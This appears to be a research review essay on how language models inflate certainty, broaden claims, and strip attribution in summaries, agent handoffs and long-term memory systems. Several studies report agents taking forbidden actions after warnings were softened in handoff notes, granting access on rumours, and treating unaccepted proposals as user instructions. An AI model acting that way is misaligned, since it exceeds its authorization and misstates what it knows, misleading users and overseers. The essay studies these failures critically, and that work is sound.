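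Most of the changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only pairs that GPT-5.4-mini rated as clearly different, the range for news rewriting fell from 44–75% to 4–16%, but four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Some of GPT-5.4-mini's ratings are odd. One X-ray report said that fluid around the heart would be difficult to exclude, and the rewrite said that it was difficult to tell whether there was any fluid. GPT-5.4-mini rated the rewrite as clearly more certain.

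A second classifier, which scores each text separately, found changes in 29% to 42% of the news rewrites. In the table, Llama 3.3 lowers certainty in X-ray reports more often than it raises it, but the second classifier found that Llama raised certainty in 11.8% of its X-ray paraphrases and lowered it in 1.2%. The table's result for Llama may therefore come from the way GPT-5.4-mini judges certainty.

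Having more hedged sentences to work on doesn't fully explain why the models tended to make claims firmer. Belem and colleagues compared the most certain quarter of the scientific sentences with the least certain quarter. Four of the five models raised certainty in 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences but lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones.

People inflate findings too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the media inflated about 30% of scientific findings. By their own measure, certainty changed in 23.9% of human-written news sentences about the findings they used, and in at least 44% of each model's sentences. The comparison isn't controlled, because journalists may have known more about a study than one sentence from it.

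Larger models didn't always preserve certainty better. In news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of sentences, fewer than Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than GPT-5.4-nano, but raised certainty in only 15.1%. It lowered certainty in the remaining 31.0%, so its readers would more often see claims stated too cautiously than too confidently.

GPT-5.4-nano had a low distortion rate, but it often kept the researchers' own phrases, such as "We find", where Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini wrote that scientists had "discovered" something. "We find" preserves the original certainty but misreports the source, because the model has only read about the finding. Korean three-year-olds made a similar mistake when they repeated the toy duck's story with the duck's own verb ending.

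### Rewriting a rewrite

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output five times in a row. With scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. With X-ray sentences, Claude Haiku 4.5's text expressed more certainty than the original in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Later paraphrases added less than the first. If each had raised certainty in 20% of the sentences that hadn't yet changed, the total would have reached about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

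In one chain, a report that there "could be" small amounts of fluid around the lungs changed in two small steps, first to say that they "may be present" and then that they "are present". The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per word as the scientific ones, so the models had more hedges to remove. This was partly because the researchers chose hedged sentences, so ordinary X-ray reports might change less.

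For people, Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025), in *Who Remembers What?*, ran chains of five participants, each of whom summarised the previous person's summary in 50 to 60 words. Language models did the same task. To detect invented content, the researchers had another model estimate, at each step,

1 − P(the original implies the summary)

and averaged the results. Human chains scored 0.54. Chains run with Llama 3, Mistral Saba, Qwen2.5, Gemma and a system called Compound Beta scored between 0.18 and 0.34, where lower is better. Human summaries also drifted further in meaning at each step. The study's conclusion states that model-only chains drift the most, but its own figures show the opposite.

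Certainty inflation should worsen this score, because "the server may be unused" doesn't imply "the server is unused". But the score also counts every other kind of invention, and it doesn't penalise added hedges, since "is unused" does imply "may be unused", so a model could score well by being vague. Chains with one person and one model scored between 0.18 and 0.20, but they had only two steps, so they can't show that mixing people and models helps.

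### Broader claims from the same findings

A summary can overstate a claim without sounding any more certain. "The drug helped the patients in this trial" and "the drug helps patients" sound equally certain, but the first reports an observation and the second is an inference about patients outside the trial.

Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), looked for this in 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten models. They counted a claim as broad if it did any of the following:

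- It described a whole category, such as "children" or "parental warmth", without a number or a word like "many".
- It reported the result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

One trial, for example, found that drinking caffeinated coffee did not lead to significantly more of one kind of extra heartbeat. ChatGPT's summary stated this in the present tense, as a general fact about coffee. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the original texts had made such broad claims, not whether the claims were justified.

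Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 made a broad claim. The table shows how many of the summaries made one, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an added instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Across all the abstracts, summaries by six of the ten models differed significantly from the originals, the exceptions being the three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models tended to broaden claims more, but the newest model tested dates from early 2025.

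Peters and Chin-Yee also used 100 full medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries made broad claims about as often as the articles did. For summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high as for the experts' summaries. The difference in percentages is smaller than that ratio suggests. If 50% of the experts' summaries had made a broad claim, 83% of the models' summaries would have. The experts were also writing for other experts, so the gap may be smaller when models are compared with writers who have more reason to exaggerate, such as university press officers.

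A claim's breadth and certainty can change independently. Many of the broad claims contained hedges such as "may" or "suggests", so a model can add a hedge and still claim more than the study found. This may be why the Claude models did well here while Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the highest distortion rates in Belem and colleagues' news task, though the two studies also used different models and tasks.

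### Asking for accuracy

The instruction to avoid inaccuracies backfired for most models. Across all the models, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how people think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they haven't tested that explanation.

Belem and colleagues had more success when they added three instructions, which told the models to keep the meaning, not to invent anything and not to change the certainty. On average, the instructions lowered the distortion rate from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Only the instruction about certainty stopped the models from raising certainty more often than they lowered it. But it mostly balanced the two kinds of error, which is little help to a reader who has only one summary.

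The two studies also found different effects of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. At 0, a model always picks the word it rates most likely. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, and recommend 0 for important work. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 increased distortion in all five of their models, by 9% to 20%, mostly towards more certainty. Both results may be right, since one study measured breadth and the other certainty, but setting the temperature to 0 may produce narrower claims that sound too sure.

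### Summaries that change a decision

None of these measures shows whether the changes matter to anyone who acts on a summary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested this on 300 sections of quarterly filings where managers discuss results and 297 transcripts of investor calls, all from the largest US companies. GPT-5.4-mini summarized each text to about 4% of its length. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 then classified the outlook as bearish, neutral or bullish, based on either the original or the summary.

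| What the models read | Judgment changed, filings | Judgment changed, calls |
|---|---|---|
| The original, a second time | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary that had to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The original with its least informative words deleted | 49.8% | 59.7% |

The first row shows how much change comes from chance alone. To explain the rest, Lee and colleagues split the filings into single facts. Context, such as a caveat, a comparison or an offsetting cost, made up 25% of the facts in the originals but 9% in the summaries. When they added the missing context to summaries that had changed a model's judgment, the original judgment returned in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored it in 16% to 19%, so up to half of the improvement may come from having more text. For the calls, context helped only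 slightly more than other facts.

To check whether the changed judgments were also worse, Lee and colleagues compared a commercial product's forecasts with later share prices. From their figures, the correlation with actual returns was about 13% lower for forecasts based on ordinary summaries than for those based on the originals. It was 8% higher for forecasts based on summaries written to keep the context, which a model had then checked against the source. Compression can evidently improve a forecast if it keeps the right information.

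Summaries don't always remove hedges. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had Qwen2-7B, a small and fairly old model, summarise the transcripts of 74 Japanese medical videos. The summaries contained far fewer conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe" and "I wonder", but more formal ones, such as "it is considered that". Tentative words and words that express certainty both became rarer.

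Even so, the summaries misled another model that had to identify misinformation. It recognised 63 of the 64 misleading videos from full transcripts, but only 32 from summaries. With summaries it also recognised more of the sound videos, eight out of ten instead of four, so the summaries made videos in general seem more credible. Wake and colleagues think that polished prose and a higher share of technical and institutional terms made the videos seem authoritative. Changes in hedging can't be the whole explanation, because the model also missed nine misleading videos when it read selected sentences from the transcripts, where hedging had hardly changed.

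### Doubts that a handoff leaves behind

A summary has room for a hedge, but many handoffs between agents don't, because a search engine accepts only a query and a server accepts only a command. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that such interfaces pass on a decision and discard the uncertainty behind it.

In their example, an agent chooses between three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and in another 36%, 34% and 30%. It sends the first query both times, so whoever receives the query can't tell a firm choice from a near tie. Entropy measures how much uncertainty has disappeared:

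H = −Σ p log₂ p

This gives 0.33 bits for the first case and 1.58 bits for the second, almost the maximum for three options. The query has an entropy of 0 in both cases. Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering, because the tidy form of the query makes a doubtful decision look reliable. The same argument applies to sources, because the command that switches off the old server is identical whether the agent checked the connections or relied on the engineer's word.

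The next agent can check a claim for itself. Shi and colleagues rightly point out that it may notice weak evidence but can't recover what the first agent was unsure about. That loss doesn't always matter. Checking the server's connections again would be more useful than having a record of the first agent's doubts.

Their main experiment used Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, on questions that require facts from several web pages. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They labelled the model uncertain on a question if its answers were spread over many groups. They tested how well a classifier could predict that label from different kinds of handoff. The classifier did worst with the answer alone, better with a confidence score or a written description of the doubt, and best with data from the model's internal activations.

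Shi and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that agents should pass on some of their internal state with each decision because a single score loses too much. The label comes from a single number, the spread of the answers, divided into "high" and "low". A score that reported this number would have predicted the label perfectly, so the result shows only that the score they used was poor. The classifier also had no task to carry out. In a separate comparison, models that received a signal of uncertainty were less overconfident about earlier output, which is better evidence that passing on uncertainty is useful.

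A handoff written in sentences can include a warning, but it may lose its force. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented office tasks, such as sending a supplier summary that needs security approval. A model first noted correctly that the approval was missing. A model then wrote a handoff note, and a model acted on that note in a separate step without seeing the full rules.

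| How the note was written | Warning lost its force | Forbidden action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the warning on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed the warning over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fitted the warning into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |

In one example, the note still mentions the approval but calls it a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. This makes the plan seem safer than it is, because the objection to it now sounds optional. Certainty inflation has the same effect on the reader, even though here a firm statement has become weaker.

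These percentages don't show how often ordinary handoffs fail, because the researchers designed the conditions to put pressure on the warning and told the acting model not to let mere caveats stop it. In a follow-up with 64 notes, models acting on the notes took the forbidden action 85.2% of the time, but never did so after the researchers restored the full warning. Telling the models to check for authorisation lowered the rate to 1.6%, but left the note just as misleading for the next reader.

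### Why rewrites change a claim's standing

Belem and colleagues asked the models about each scientific claim to find out whether they believed or doubted it. The answers had almost no connection to whether the models strengthened or weakened the claim.

Pressure to be brief explains some of the inflation. Hedges and attributions take up words, and a sentence is usually grammatical without them. In Belem and colleagues' data, shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty. But among news rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still raised certainty in about 45% to 55% of cases. The financial summaries also suggest that length isn't decisive, because the versions in the table were about equally short but changed the models' judgment at very different rates.

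Asking for a news story instead of a paraphrase also raised Claude Haiku 4.5's distortion rate by 27 percentage points and Gemini's by 15, and both models used typical phrases from science journalism. They may have learned from journalists to leave out hedges, but their distortion rates were well above the journalists' 23.9%. Simple language doesn't seem to be the cause, because four of the five models changed certainty less often when they simplified X-ray sentences for patients than when they paraphrased them.

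The third explanation is training that rewards confident answers. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further on human ratings, and raters may prefer answers that sound sure and apply widely. Peters and Chin-Yee favour this explanation, and Belem and colleagues cite an experiment in which a preference for confident wording appeared after such training. But that experiment was about answering questions, and neither study compared the same model's rewrites before and after the training. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then still a preview, broadened claims less than most of the other new models. One model is weak evidence, however, and a preview has probably had much of the same training. GPT-5.4 presumably had it too, yet it weakened claims in news stories twice as often as it strengthened them.

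## What happens when a claim is stored in long-term memory

An agent summarising a report can usually reread it, but an agent with long-term memory often can't reread a past conversation. Its memory system has rewritten the conversation into short facts, a step called consolidation, and the agent later sees only those facts. In experiments from 2026, several memory products left out who had made a claim, and agents then acted on the stored version as established fact. How often this happens depends on the product, the model that writes the notes and the kind of conversation. In some tests, agents did almost as badly when they could see the whole conversation, so storage isn't always the cause.

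### Where each source type can disappear

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, a set of tests for agents with memory, describe the process with three functions:

M = Extract(D), R(q) = Retrieve(q, M), y = G(q, R(q))

Storing and using a claim takes five steps: extract, rewrite, store, retrieve and act. The system extracts claims from past conversations, usually rewriting them as short sentences, and software stores them in memory. When a new request arrives, a search retrieves related memories, and the model uses them to write its answer.

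This invented table follows the claims of the agent that moved the database.

| Source type | What the agent had | What it reads a month later | Where the source disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | A log line giving 02:10 | The backup ended at 02:10 | Store: no link to the log, and no date |
| Told | The engineer's message | The old server is unused | Rewrite: the engineer is gone |
| Inferred | Falling disk use | The transfer is complete | Rewrite: the evidence is gone |
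| Assumed | A guess that the log is in UTC | The company's logs are in UTC | Extract: the system accepted a guess |
| Recalled | General knowledge about version 16 | The company's database supports the feature | Extract: general knowledge became a fact about this company |

Some designers try to prevent the last two. For most kinds of memory, the admission rules in *DyadMem* (2026) accept only what someone stated or explicitly confirmed, and exclude common knowledge and the assistant's own guesses. But according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, the typical agent log stores the text without its source, time or level of trust.

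Storing an inference without its evidence can be worse than storing nothing. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found that a model with an empty memory tends to abstain, while a model whose memory holds a wrong conclusion without the work that led to it repeats the conclusion confidently. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) points out that even a correct conclusion can mislead if the reasons for it later stop holding.

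The search can also return a claim without the record that limits it. In an example from *Knowing the Store* (2026), a user plans a Saturday hike and then cancels it, and the agent retrieves the plan but not the cancellation.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) examines which step fails most often. In its test conversations, an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining cold sales pitches without asking the user. In one version the user accepts, and in another they move on without replying to the proposal. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it in the first case and ask in the second. The researchers traced each error to the step where the evidence of acceptance, or of its limits, was lost.

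| What the agent worked from | Lost in writing | Lost in retrieval | Available but not used | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 0% | 0% | 71% | 29% |
| Mem0 | 28% | 35% | 20% | 17% |
| A-Mem | 5% | 55% | 20% | 20% |
| MemOS | 12% | 24% | 47% | 17% |
| LangMem | 46% | 0% | 31% | 23% |

The percentages are shares of each system's errors, so they don't show which system made the most. Qwen3.8-Flash handled both versions correctly in 14% of pairs with the full conversation, and in 9% to 23% with the four memory systems. A perfect memory would therefore have fixed only part of the problem.

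### Passing remarks become records

In *Manufactured Confidence* (June 2026), Kwon studied the rewriting step by comparing Mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversation into standalone facts, with a simple store that keeps every message word for word. In each test, a user mentioned that a colleague called Alice had become an administrator. In one test, the remark came between a complaint about the coffee machine and a goodbye, and Mem0 stored it as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026."

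Both products turned all five wordings of the remark into plain facts, with no sign that anyone had said them. The verbatim store did not do this to any of them. Kwon then tried four models as Mem0's writer, and each stored at least four of the five wordings without any mark of uncertainty.

Kwon calls the remarks hedged, but the five wordings contain no "maybe" or "I think", and one begins "Just confirming". The stored versions mainly lost the attribution, so something the agent had been told became a plain statement of fact. The verbatim store got a perfect score because the scoring method looked for words such as "said" or the label "user:", and that store puts "user:" in front of every message.

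A smaller test used real hedges on Zep, a product that stores facts as links in a graph and updates them over time. Zep stored no unqualified fact in any of the 12 cases where someone was described as "probably" an admin. But it stored 11 of 12 rumours as unqualified facts, and it removed the attribution from all 12 attributed claims, although it kept the original message alongside.

In *FACTWASH* (August 2026), Kwon gave ten hedged or second-hand reports to Mem0 2.0.7. Mem0 wrote nothing for two and eight notes for the rest, five of which a word-matching checker flagged as having lost something. Mem0 turned "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" into a statement that she was promoted "around late July or early August 2026", a date nobody had mentioned. Five out of eight is a rough figure, because the checker also wrongly flagged one of five notes based on well-sourced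 statements and misses many unfamiliar phrasings.

*FACTWASH* is also the original source of two often misleading numbers, 55% and 7%. Kwon had a model extract notes from the published emails of the energy company Enron, then labelled 101 of the notes without seeing the checker's verdicts. Of the 94 usable notes, 29 would have misled a later reader. Kwon compared these 29 with 20 misleading notes from conversations.

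| Where the notes came from | Misleading notes | Of these, lost a hedge, attribution, negation or scope |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations containing hearsay | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| Business email | 29 | 2 (7%) |

The percentages are shares of the misleading notes, not of all notes. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, a later paper on storing certainty in labelled fields, Kwon (2026) describes 55% of all writes from hearsay as affected, which makes the problem sound more common than the data show. Only 2 of the 94 notes in the email sample had this fault, even though Kwon had oversampled notes that the checker flagged. The conversations were also written to contain hearsay, so 55% is probably too high for ordinary talk. Kwon did all the email labelling alone, and the labels from a second pass matched the first set only 70% of the time.

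The other 27 misleading email notes contained wrong, invented or inferred claims. One note read "Lynn works with Steve in logistics", but the sender had only asked them whether logistics could build a report. This is also a source error, because the note presents the model's guess as something stated in the email. A checker that looks for dropped hedges can't find this error, because the email contained no hedge.

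### Facts that may no longer be true

A remark that was true when somebody made it can be false by the time the agent reads it back. Kwon wrote sessions in which a user mentions early on that Alice is an admin and then talks about other things. Alice's access later drops to viewer, the lowest level. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to decide access requests using only the stored notes.

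When the session mentioned that Alice was no longer an admin, Mem0 and LangMem both updated their notes, and the agent didn't wrongly grant any requests. When the change happened outside the session, both products still listed her as an admin in all four cases, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with Mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

A memory system can't record a change that never appears in its input, so a stored note should be judged by whether it gives a reader reason to check the claim. Kwon writes that the stored fact has no trace of its age, but the Mem0 note quoted in the paper includes an approximate date. LangMem's note gives the date of the promotion as "last week", which will be wrong by next year. Neither note shows that the claim came from a passing remark.

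The experiment also doesn't show that rewriting caused the wrong decisions, because it had no verbatim store for comparison. In the test with passing remarks, four of the five models granted just as many requests when they read the user's own words, and only Sonnet 4.6 questioned them.

*Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on newer products, run in September 2026. "I am working at Corvida" suggests a job that may be temporary, while "I work at Corvida" suggests a settled one. In 210 of 381 matched pairs, three models that wrote notes under a fixed instruction changed the first form to the second and left the second alone, and they never did the reverse. The products did the same, though at very different rates.

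| Product | Model writing the notes | Statements that lost "is working" |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 2.0.19 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49 of 128 |
| Mem0 2.0.19 | Gemini 3 Flash | 15 of 128 |
| Graphiti 0.30.1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 of 95 |
| Letta 0.16.8 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62 of 90 |

With Gemini 3 Flash, Mem0 kept the cue in most cases, and all three products kept an explicit end date. Asking the writer to preserve tense solved the problem for GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3-8B but made it worse for two other models.

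Panthi and colleagues then let agents either act on a note or first ask the user to confirm it. GLM-5.2 acted without asking on 64% of notes worded with "works" and 40% of those worded with "is working". The difference was smaller for Gemini 3 Flash and reversed for Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 asked about every note that was at least a month old, however it was worded. Such agents are much safer than the ones Kwon tested, but their users will have to confirm many facts that haven't changed. The prompt told the agents when to rely on memory and when to confirm, so agents without that guidance may ask less often.

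### Firm wording counts for more than a named source

Rewriting "a user thinks Alice is an admin" as "Alice is an admin" removes both the source and the hedge. To test their effects separately, Kwon put the same false claim directly into the prompt in seven forms, without using the memory products. Five models then decided whether to grant requests, deny them or escalate them to someone else.

The table shows how often each model wrongly granted access. A model that fully believed the claim would wrongly grant 81% of requests, because the other 19% were requests that a viewer was allowed to make or that even an admin was not allowed to make.

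| How the prompt described Alice | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, from the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" she is an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
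| "A user thinks" she is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Naming an ordinary user as the source made a clear difference only for Haiku, while hedges sharply reduced wrong grants in every model. Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confidently a claim is stated, not to its source. That is a fair summary of the second row, but the third row adds little evidence for it, because a bare claim already scored the maximum and a more authoritative source couldn't raise the score.

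The result is also compatible with agents paying some attention to sources. Kwon's task records only the final decision, and a partial discount for hearsay, like the one Jhang measured, may never change a "grant" to a "deny".

In a second task, the agents had to approve expenses using a remembered budget that was too high. The source again made no difference, and hedges helped less than in the first task. When the amount was preceded by "probably around", four of the five models wrongly approved nearly as many expenses as they did with a firm figure. That isn't unreasonable, since a budget described that way is presumably close to the stated amount.

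Adding "reportedly" did little to make the models more cautious. When the prompt described Alice as "reportedly an admin", four of the five models wrongly granted 81% of requests, the same rate as for the claim without the hedge, and Llama granted 68%. Kwon read the reasons the models gave. GPT-4o-mini and Llama seem to have missed the hedge. Neither mentioned the doubt in any of its 19 grants, and some of their explanations shortened "reportedly an admin" to "an admin". Sonnet pointed out in 18 of 19 cases that the claim was unverified, but granted access anyway.

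Other hearsay phrases had no consistent effect. "I heard" stopped Sonnet from wrongly granting any requests but made no difference to Llama. GPT-5.4, the strongest model Kwon tried, wrongly granted only 5% of requests across three kinds of hearsay, compared with 27% to 54% for the five main models. Newer models may have much less of this problem, though GPT-5.4-mini still wrongly granted 41%.

### Why warnings failed and a second source worked

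A warning might keep agents from trusting stored claims too much. Kwon tested a label that marked the remembered clearance as unverified, using both false and true memories.

| Model | False memory, no label: wrongly granted | False memory, "unverified": wrongly granted | True memory, "unverified": escalated needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
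| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The label did nothing to stop GPT-4o-mini and Qwen from acting on false memories. It helped the two Claude models, but also made them escalate many requests they should have decided themselves. Kwon suggests that models ignore a label because the sentence beside it is still firm, whereas a hedge changes the claim itself. This may be right, but the phrase "recorded but never verified" means much the same as the label, and it stopped nearly every wrong grant in the seven-framings test. Small differences in wording evidently have a large effect on these models.

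An explicit instruction not to trust the memory eliminated wrong grants in all five models. It also made them escalate every request when the memory was true, because they had been told to escalate any decision that depended on the memory, and every decision did. Neither kind of warning indicates whether Alice is an admin, so neither can help an agent tell a true memory from a false one.

Kwon also gave three of the models access to a company directory that listed Alice's real clearance. All three then decided every request correctly without escalating any, even without the instruction to distrust the memory. But the directory was always right and was labeled authoritative in the prompt, so the agents could have ignored their memory. Like the trusted check in the binder scenarios, the experiment supports looking up anything important again. It doesn't show that agents can weigh two doubtful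 sources against each other.

Kwon acknowledges other limits. The scenarios are artificial, so they can't show how often any of this happens in real use. In the main tests, the agent had only the memory to go on, which few sensible access systems would allow. Newer models have since replaced all five that were tested. Kwon also improved the notes by prompting the writer to keep hedges and attributions. Wrong grants based on hearsay then fell from 45% to 10%, and firm statements stayed usable.

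### Beliefs and proposals that turn into facts

Users also tell their agents things that are wrong. In July 2026, Xiang and colleagues tested this by asking an agent questions such as whether the Great Wall is visible from space, when its memory included the user saying they learned at school that it is. The user does believe this, but their belief isn't evidence that the wall is visible.

| What the agent had | Qwen3-8B, correct | Qwen3-8B, matched the belief | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, correct | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, matched the belief |
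|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49% | 27% | 74% | 19% |
| The full conversation | 31% | 45% | 62% | 33% |
| One of seven memory systems | 26–36% | 44–65% | 56–63% | 32–43% |

All seven memory systems made both models less accurate, but giving the models the full conversation lowered their accuracy by about as much. Rewriting can't explain that second drop, because the full conversation wasn't rewritten. The belief seems to have influenced the models' answers even when the text showed exactly who had expressed it.

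In another test, the user's preference competed with evidence, for example a favourite laptop against one with better specifications. Here some systems helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was right 60% of the time with the full conversation, 83% with A-Mem and 84% with a plain search over stored passages, but only 4% with LightMem. The low score may be because LightMem often retrieved the preference without the evidence, as it did in 89% of cases with Qwen3-8B. Across Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem, 61% to 62% of Qwen3-8B's errors in the whole benchmark came after the search had found the relevant memory.

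A general warning had mixed effects, as it did in Kwon's experiments. Reminding DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate raised its accuracy on conflicts by 32 points when it had the full conversation. The reminder also lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the agent should have used the user's preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" made most results worse.

An agent can store its own suggestion in memory and later treat it as the user's wish. Chen and colleagues ran Hermes and OpenJarvis, two complete personal agents, with their own memory software. When the agents stored proposals that the user had never accepted, they recorded 86% to 100% of them as confirmed information or facts about the user. With Qwen3.8-Flash, switching memory on made the agents carry out unaccepted proposals more often, by 14 percentage points for Hermes and 11 for OpenJarvis.

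This is the most serious source error in these experiments, because it turns the agent's idea into an instruction from someone with authority. But silence is ambiguous in real conversations. In a large collection of chats, Chen and colleagues found that users accepted 41% of the assistant's proposals only implicitly and didn't take up another 24%. People might disagree about many of these cases too.

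### Updates that correct one error and keep another

Some agents keep a single running note and rewrite it after every action. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, write this as

pₜ = f(g, pₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The new note pₜ depends on the task g, the previous note, the last action a and the latest observation o. The model therefore receives an old mistake together with the evidence against it, and has to detect that they conflict.

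In October 2026, Choi and colleagues described an agent working in a simulated science laboratory. The agent had noted that it was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. A new observation showed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The agent corrected the room in its note but kept the claim about the substance. It repeated that claim over several more updates, despite seeing an empty pot each time, until the claim became vague and then disappeared. Meanwhile, the location in the note became wrong again.

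The agent had seen that the pot was empty, but its note kept an older, unsupported claim. The model can't distinguish observations from unsupported claims once both are sentences in a note. The older claim eventually disappeared, but the note never recorded that the pot was empty, so this wasn't a correction. A test that counted only false claims would have scored the disappearance as an improvement.

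This is a single case from a small model with 3 billion parameters, and the researchers picked it out afterwards. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence that repeated rewriting does damage. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 puzzles in one set without any memory. Zhang, Lin and colleagues then gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update a file of general lessons after each. After ten rounds it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

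Newer models that managed their own memory also declined, though later and by less in some cases. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%. These notes hold puzzle-solving lessons rather than claims from different sources, so the experiment can't show whether attributions would be lost at the same rate. But agents allowed to keep the original solutions mostly kept them, and they solved about twice as many puzzles as agents that had to rewrite everything.

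## Ways to keep the source attached to a claim

Developers have tried several ways to keep sources attached to claims. Some memory systems put the source in a labelled field, some link each claim to the original text, and some record what each conclusion is based on so that software can withdraw the conclusion later. In one test from October 2026, the last method cut a common kind of unsafe action from 62% of cases to 0.3%. All these methods depend on a model recording the right information. Philosophers have also disputed whether a reasoner should remember the grounds for its beliefs.

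### Should a reasoner remember its reasons?

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that people don't need to remember why they believe things. As Feldman (1989) summarises the argument in a review of the book, people generally can't remember their original justifications, and they shouldn't try, because it would clutter their minds with unneeded information. If they had to give up every belief whose justification they had forgotten, they would lose most of what they believe. Harman thought people should keep a belief until they positively believe that their reasons for it are bad.

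The worry about clutter applies only to explicit beliefs, because Harman (1984) assumed that a mind can hold only a limited number of them. A person can implicitly believe that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, and endless similar sums, without clutter.

Feldman objected that people who forget one justification often have another. He no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that he was usually right about prominent politicians and that nobody had corrected him lately. But if he believed that next Sunday would be sunny, with no forecast and no such reason to trust his memory, the belief would be unjustified even if nothing had undermined it. An agent's month-old note that the old server is unused is more like the belief about Sunday, because servers get reused and the agent probably has no record of how often its notes about them turn out to be right.

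Harman's argument also depends on a limit that affects only one part of an agent, the model's context. Every line the model reads takes up context and may distract it, while an extra line on disk uses almost no resources. An agent can therefore keep its reasons on disk and read them only when it needs them.

### A program that withdraws its conclusions

The computer scientist Jon Doyle published a program in 1979 that keeps such records, called a truth maintenance system. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, describes how it works and defends it against Harman. The program stores each reason as a triple:

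(I, O, c)

The program must hold the claim c if it holds every claim in the list I and none of the claims in the list O. The list O lets the program make assumptions, which it keeps only while it holds no claim in O. If both lists are empty, c is a premise. Every claim the program holds must also have a noncircular argument supporting it.

Suppose the agent moving the database holds the four claims D, T, U and S.

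| Claim | Source type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| D: Disk use has been falling | Seen | ({ }, { }, D) |
| T: The transfer is complete | Inferred | ({D}, {C}, T) |
| U: The old server is unused | Told | ({ }, { }, U) |
| S: It is safe to switch off the old server | Inferred | ({T, U}, { }, S) |

C is the claim that the copy job crashed. The agent has no reason to believe C, so it holds T, and therefore S.

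Then it finds an error message showing that the job did crash, and adds C as a premise. The reason for T no longer holds, so the program withdraws T, along with S, which depended on T. It keeps D and U. The error message doesn't mention the old server or switching anything off, so an agent with only a list of four sentences would have to notice the connection itself.

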